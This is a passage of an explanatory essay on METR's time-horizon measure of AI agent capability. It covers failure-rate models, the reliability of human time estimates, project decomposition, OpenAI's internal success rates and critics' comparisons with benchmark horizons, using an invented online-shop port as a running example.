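The shop falls between these two cases. Different agents could build the product pages and the refund rules at the same time, but both depend on the design of the new database, and somebody has to connect them. Treating the shop as five tasks leaves out that work, along with the work of specifying each part well enough to hand it over, so the 214-hour figure overstates what the agent can do.

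### Constant failure rate or walls

The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but there are different explanations for this. The simplest comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of success then halves with every additional *h* of human time:

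*p* = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

On this account, the 80% horizon is always about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The ratio is about a third because three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have about a 51% chance of all succeeding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Ord compared this ratio with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of 0.25 was close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the data are. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

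The calculation for the shop also multiplies the chances of the parts, but the risk per hour varies greatly between them. A constant failure rate that gives the same 13% chance of success over all 400 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 136 hours. At that rate, the 120 hours of pages would succeed only 54% of the time instead of 98%, and the 60 hours of data migration 74% of the time instead of 30%.

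The alternative explanation is that some kinds of work stop an agent on every attempt. A task's length then matters mainly because a longer task is more likely to include such work. The two explanations lead to different advice for the shop's owner. Suppose a person takes over the business logic and data migration, which are 140 of the 400 hours. With the invented chances, the agent's success rate on the rest is 86%. Under a constant failure rate it is 26%, because each of the remaining 260 hours carries the same risk.

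They also differ on whether trying again helps. If each attempt at the shop had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 57% of the time, though this would help only if somebody could recognise the success. But if nobody recorded the tax change and the payment records are gone, all six attempts will fail at the same point.

One way to compare the explanations is by the ratio of the 50% and 80% horizons. The table applies the formula for the 80% horizon to the slopes and 50% horizons that Zhao estimated from METR's 2026 data. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

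| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.1 hours | 41 minutes | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 52 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 2.1 hours | 0.13 |

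Every ratio is below 0.32, and the models with the longest horizons have the lowest ratios. These models fail at fairly short tasks and succeed at long ones more often than a constant rate would predict. Walls would produce this pattern if they occurred in some tasks of every length.

But part of the pattern may come from the method. In METR's experiment with perfect results on short tasks, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.22. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR (2026) explained in a January note that the fit has too few parameters to estimate the 80% horizon separately, so an agent that gets better at long, difficult tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

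Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. He also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, which matters because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

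Zhao objected in November that the curve can't show what happens within a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour. Each task has a constant failure rate. The overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 45% on 16-hour tasks. It drops quickly and then levels off because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks but still completes most of the easy ones. This could look like the agent becoming more reliable as it works. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

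Repeated runs of a model on the same task tend to have the same outcome. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If runs were independent, METR's curves imply that all of a model's runs on a task would agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time.

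Even with a constant failure rate, tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty, so we should expect some agreement between runs. Zhao's analysis allows for this. If failure within each task happens at a constant rate, and the mix of difficulties doesn't change with length, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. For four runs, the task is four times as long. The length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. If walls were the only cause of failure, the two lengths would be the same, since an agent that succeeded once would succeed every time. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría that measured this on METR's data and found that the horizon for four runs was shorter by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over the models, which is between the two predictions.

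For the five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao found more agreement between runs than a constant failure rate allows, even when comparing only runs from different batches. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models clearly showed this excess when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he used only tasks with measured human times. Zhao notes that the excess could arise because the failure rate rises as mistakes accumulate, or because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person.

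METR's data therefore give some support to the idea of walls, but chance also plays a large part. The invented shop has both, with pages that almost always work and a data migration that usually fails. But the data can't show which kinds of work would be walls in a port, because few of METR's self-contained tasks would require an agent to find out what an old price meant.

### How good the data are for long tasks

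The shop is more than 13 times as long as the longest task METR had in March 2026, and its shortest part is twice as long as that task. METR also has few long tasks. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before the change, and used estimates for the rest.

METR calculated in its March note that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of three of a task's true time, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. If the shop's 400 hours were an estimate of this quality, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 100 hours or as high as 1,600.

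Errors like these don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimated times are more likely to have been overestimated. The 50% horizons of the strongest models are therefore probably too long. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and projecting the trend backwards. The correction shortened the longest horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 80% horizons, however, are probably too short.

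A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A model that happens to be good at this kind of work gains several hours, just as an agent that happened to be bad at data migration would fail the whole shop project.

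Changing the suite also changed the estimates for other models. In January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. This interval was narrower than the one from the old suite, which had an upper limit of more than 21 hours.

METR's May warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to this suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on newer and harder tasks, but Zhao and Nguyen and Fithian used the earlier suites.

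METR's formula assumes that equal proportional increases in human time mean equal increases in difficulty, which Nguyen and Fithian question. They fitted a curve that could bend, and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, but produced nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. They see no reason why the steady relationship should continue beyond the current tasks, since difficulty could flatten again or rise steeply for longer ones.

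*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found the trend more robust than the horizon of any single model. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves would move by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual programmers typically differ. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

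ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias and has asked METR for the data. If stronger programmers tended to attempt the harder tasks, the time estimates for those tasks would be too short for an ordinary programmer. The estimated horizons of the best models would then be too low, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend indicates.

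## Whether the time horizon still works for projects of weeks or months

Even if the shop took a programmer exactly 400 hours, it might not be a 400-hour task, because METR counts only coherent units of work. For example, METR does not regard searching 10 million words of text for specific items as a long task, because many people or many AI calls could share the search. An agent that finishes it hasn't shown that it can keep one long line of work going.

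### One long task or many short ones

Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to port Bun, which is roughly 6,000 hours of work. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so an even split gives about four hours per file. METR had already estimated time horizons well above four hours for the best models. Counted this way, the port is about 1,400 four-hour tasks and gives little evidence that an agent can do a single 6,000-hour task.

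That count leaves out the work of joining the files. Agents could translate them separately only because Sumner had settled the rules first, and the translated code had about 16,000 compiler errors. But agents could also divide up most of the repairs, because the compiler gave the location of every error.

With such checks, a divided project also doesn't need an agent that nearly always succeeds. Suppose an agent gets each of the 1,448 files right half the time, and a check picks out the wrong ones for another agent to retry. About 45 files would still be wrong after five rounds, and one or two after ten. Without the check, someone would have to read all 1,448 files to find the 724 or so that were wrong. The calculation assumes that earlier failures don't make the next attempt less likely to succeed, which is often untrue because repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way.

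Whether a project can be split among agents can therefore depend on the checks available as well as on the program. Carlini's agents could share the work of building Linux only once they could check their results against GCC, and the shop's refund rules have no similar check.

### Cotra's case that the measure may break down

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in March 2026 that long software projects may make the time horizon meaningless. In January she had predicted that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.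 Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

She thought agents had already passed a time horizon of 100 hours on tasks with extremely precise specifications, such as a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game. MirrorCode's tasks also have very precise specifications, because a running program determines the correct output in every case.

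Cotra's main argument is that longer projects are easier to divide into separate parts. Several people could not usefully share an hour of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A simple browser game takes about eight hours and has separable parts, but whoever writes the game logic repeatedly needs to know something about the graphics. A month-long project benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and different people can build the checkout and inventory screens at the same time. Projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller milestones. Cotra suspects that most big software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each.

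If that were completely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage, others would do the individual tasks, and good records would replace memory of the whole project. A small gain in ability could then raise the estimated horizon from weeks to years.

Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into separate pieces will fully work, because even projects with careful records benefit a lot when everyone involved understands the whole. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would. She wrote that the approach "might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects", though it was unclear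 how far it would go.

Two months is about 350 hours, so if her guess is right, the planning alone would be far too long a task for an agent, even if every piece were short enough. A port that keeps the old program's structure can avoid much of this planning, because the old files already divide the work. Sumner kept the old structure and worked out his rulebook in about three hours. Krieger, who was redesigning his tool, discarded two complete runs.

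### Measuring a project by team time

Cotra's colleague Tom proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need alone. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that the two times have been very similar for the tasks in METR's suite, which range from one second to perhaps 20 hours. They could soon diverge, and if they do, horizons based on solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

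The invented shop illustrates the change. Ten programmers could share the 120 hours of work on the pages and finish in 12. The work on old prices and refunds can't be divided this way because its steps have to happen in order. Someone has to find out that the older orders include tax, decide how the new database will store it, write refund rules that use the new format, convert the orders, compare the revenue and fix any problems the comparison reveals. Suppose these steps take 80 hours no matter how many people work on them.

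| Version of the shop | One programmer | A large team |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 400 hours | 80 hours |
| Twice as many pages | 520 hours | 80 hours |
| Twice as much work that must happen in order | 480 hours | 160 hours |

Doubling the number of pages adds more to the solo time than doubling the work that must be done in order does, but it doesn't change the team time. Measuring projects by team time would therefore give more weight to the business logic and the old data, where agents are more likely to fail, and a project would no longer count as harder just because it has more pages.

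Measuring team time would not fix everything. An employee who remembers the tax change could explain it in five minutes, so it would count as five minutes of work under both measures, even though an agent without that help might never find out about it. Team time would also be expensive to measure, because each attempt would mean paying a whole group. METR already relies on estimates of solo time for most of its long tasks.

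### METR's November update

METR's new tasks are longer than its old ones, and some are much more open-ended. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the same figure, it has been rounded up considerably, since 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

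The result is close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours and far below her March guess of more than 100, though that guess was about tasks like those in the old suite. The result is also below the earlier trend. A time horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 68 hours by November. Either the February estimate was too high, which its 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours allows, or an hour of human work on the new tasks is harder for an agent than an hour on the old ones.

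The time horizon's growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time to be robust, but that analysis kept the tasks the same.

METR also gave models work that requires judgement. One task was to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use, but they found none of the results useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical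 arguments.

One likely reason is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when the result takes months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. The shop's tax error presents the same difficulty because it might stay hidden until the annual report.

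Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates and that few of the tasks test judgement. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR therefore has a growth rate for work with checkable answers but only scattered results for other work.

### How much a 50% success rate is worth

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May to the excitement over METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He called 50% a low bar that doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative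 AI. He also thought it misleading to look only at jobs of a day or two, since software engineers may oversee projects that last months or years.

METR gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but Marcus is right that nobody has the data.

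How much the objection matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A commenter on Marcus's essay pointed out that an agent with a 50% success rate can transform research work in which a person checks every result and discards the bad ones, but would be a disaster if its output went straight to customers. Both cases arise in building the shop. An agent can redo a product page that fails its check using a few tokens. But if a faulty script converts the old orders and the shop then opens, customers may receive wrong refunds before anyone notices.

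Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. All of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, none involve other autonomous agents, few have tight resource limits, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that workplace tasks often connect to other tasks, that their goals may change along the way, and that people can disagree afterwards about whether they were done well.

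Marcus also predicted that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the real work projects in the Remote Labor Index. By July, the best score was 16.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The forecast looks sound so far, although Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has published success rates for requests that its research staff made in the course of their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

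OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method it used at the time. An AI agent looked for evidence of what had happened in each session and classified the session as a success or a failure. The agent measured difficulty by estimating how long a person would have taken. The published rates left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for November.

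Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but at only 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

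The low scores for building things do not necessarily conflict with METR's results, even though METR's tasks mostly test software engineering. Those tasks are self-contained, while code that serves models has to fit into a large system that other people are changing. It also has to be fast and keep working under heavy use, which a short test may not reveal. Writing such code is more like porting the shop than rebuilding gotree.

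Counting only "unaided" successes is a strict measure, like those used for whole projects. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so including successes with help would give a much higher rate for the same sessions. Success can also be overstated, as TechRadar mentions, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

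OpenAI's rates for two ranges of task length are enough to estimate a rough time horizon with the same logistic curve that METR fits. The calculation below treats each range as a single length in its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
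| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Over these seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6, or one doubling every five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of 3.8. The 80% horizon barely changed. The October curve is flatter than the March one, so it predicts more failures on short tasks than a steeper curve with the same 50% horizon. The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because they lie far below the range of the data, and two points are too few to test whether the fitted curve has the right shape.

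### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research work. Naam estimates that the horizon at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure agrees with the table above partly by luck, since it is higher than the company's own data imply. Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in agents' tools.

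Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and in METR's sample, each increase of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Using this rule, Naam predicted horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its internal horizon, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its internal horizon. Extrapolation doesn't explain the whole gap, because METR's own 80% estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, was about four hours, or 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI's internal horizon.

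Some of the gap arises because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, while an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. If the estimates for OpenAI's tasks reflect the speed of its own researchers, a 16-minute task there could count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts this adjustment but points out that his gaps are more than tenfold. Dividing by ten would still leave a factor of three or four, which could come from messier tasks, the rule for converting index scores, or the way OpenAI and Google judge success.

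Naam directs his strongest criticism at forecasts and calls METR's staff honest and competent. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had agents doing software tasks several months long by now. He finds that more than 100 times too long for real research work. He grants that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about performance on a benchmark.

### What the two sides disagree about

METR and its critics agree on more than the argument over the graph suggests. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, and that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs. The numbers that each side quotes differ in almost every respect:

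| | METR, November | Naam, from OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Up to 27 hours | About 16 minutes |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks | Self-contained, with checkable answers | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Human time | That of a skilled outsider, mostly estimated | Estimated from the request |

Either number would be a poor guide to the shop, because its pages and data access are more like METR's tasks, and its refund rules and old orders are more like the requests at OpenAI.

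The main dispute is whether the gap will close. A 100-fold gap is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's current rate. If AI performance improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, the forecasts would come true that much later. Naam thinks performance on real work is improving much more slowly, and that the gap widened between June and October. OpenAI's figures support this strongly at an 80% success rate but only mildly at 50%.

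But these figures could understate progress. As agents improve, researchers give them harder requests, and OpenAI warns that such changes affect its success rates. A four-hour task in October may be less clearly defined than a four-hour task in March, which would hold the success rate down even if the agents had become much better. OpenAI could test this by giving its October agents the requests from March. Epoch AI's hand-graded study of its own work is a step toward such a test, but it covers only a few kinds of task.

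Cotra and Marcus also disagree about what a project of several months consists of. Marcus thinks METR's tasks leave out the work of overseeing one, while Cotra thinks agents might do much of that work by dividing the project and keeping good records. So far, OpenAI's researchers seem to have delegated little of it. High-level planning was a minimal share of what their agents wrote between January and August, and iXBT reports that staff credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. That may reflect what researchers choose to do themselves as much as what agents can't do.
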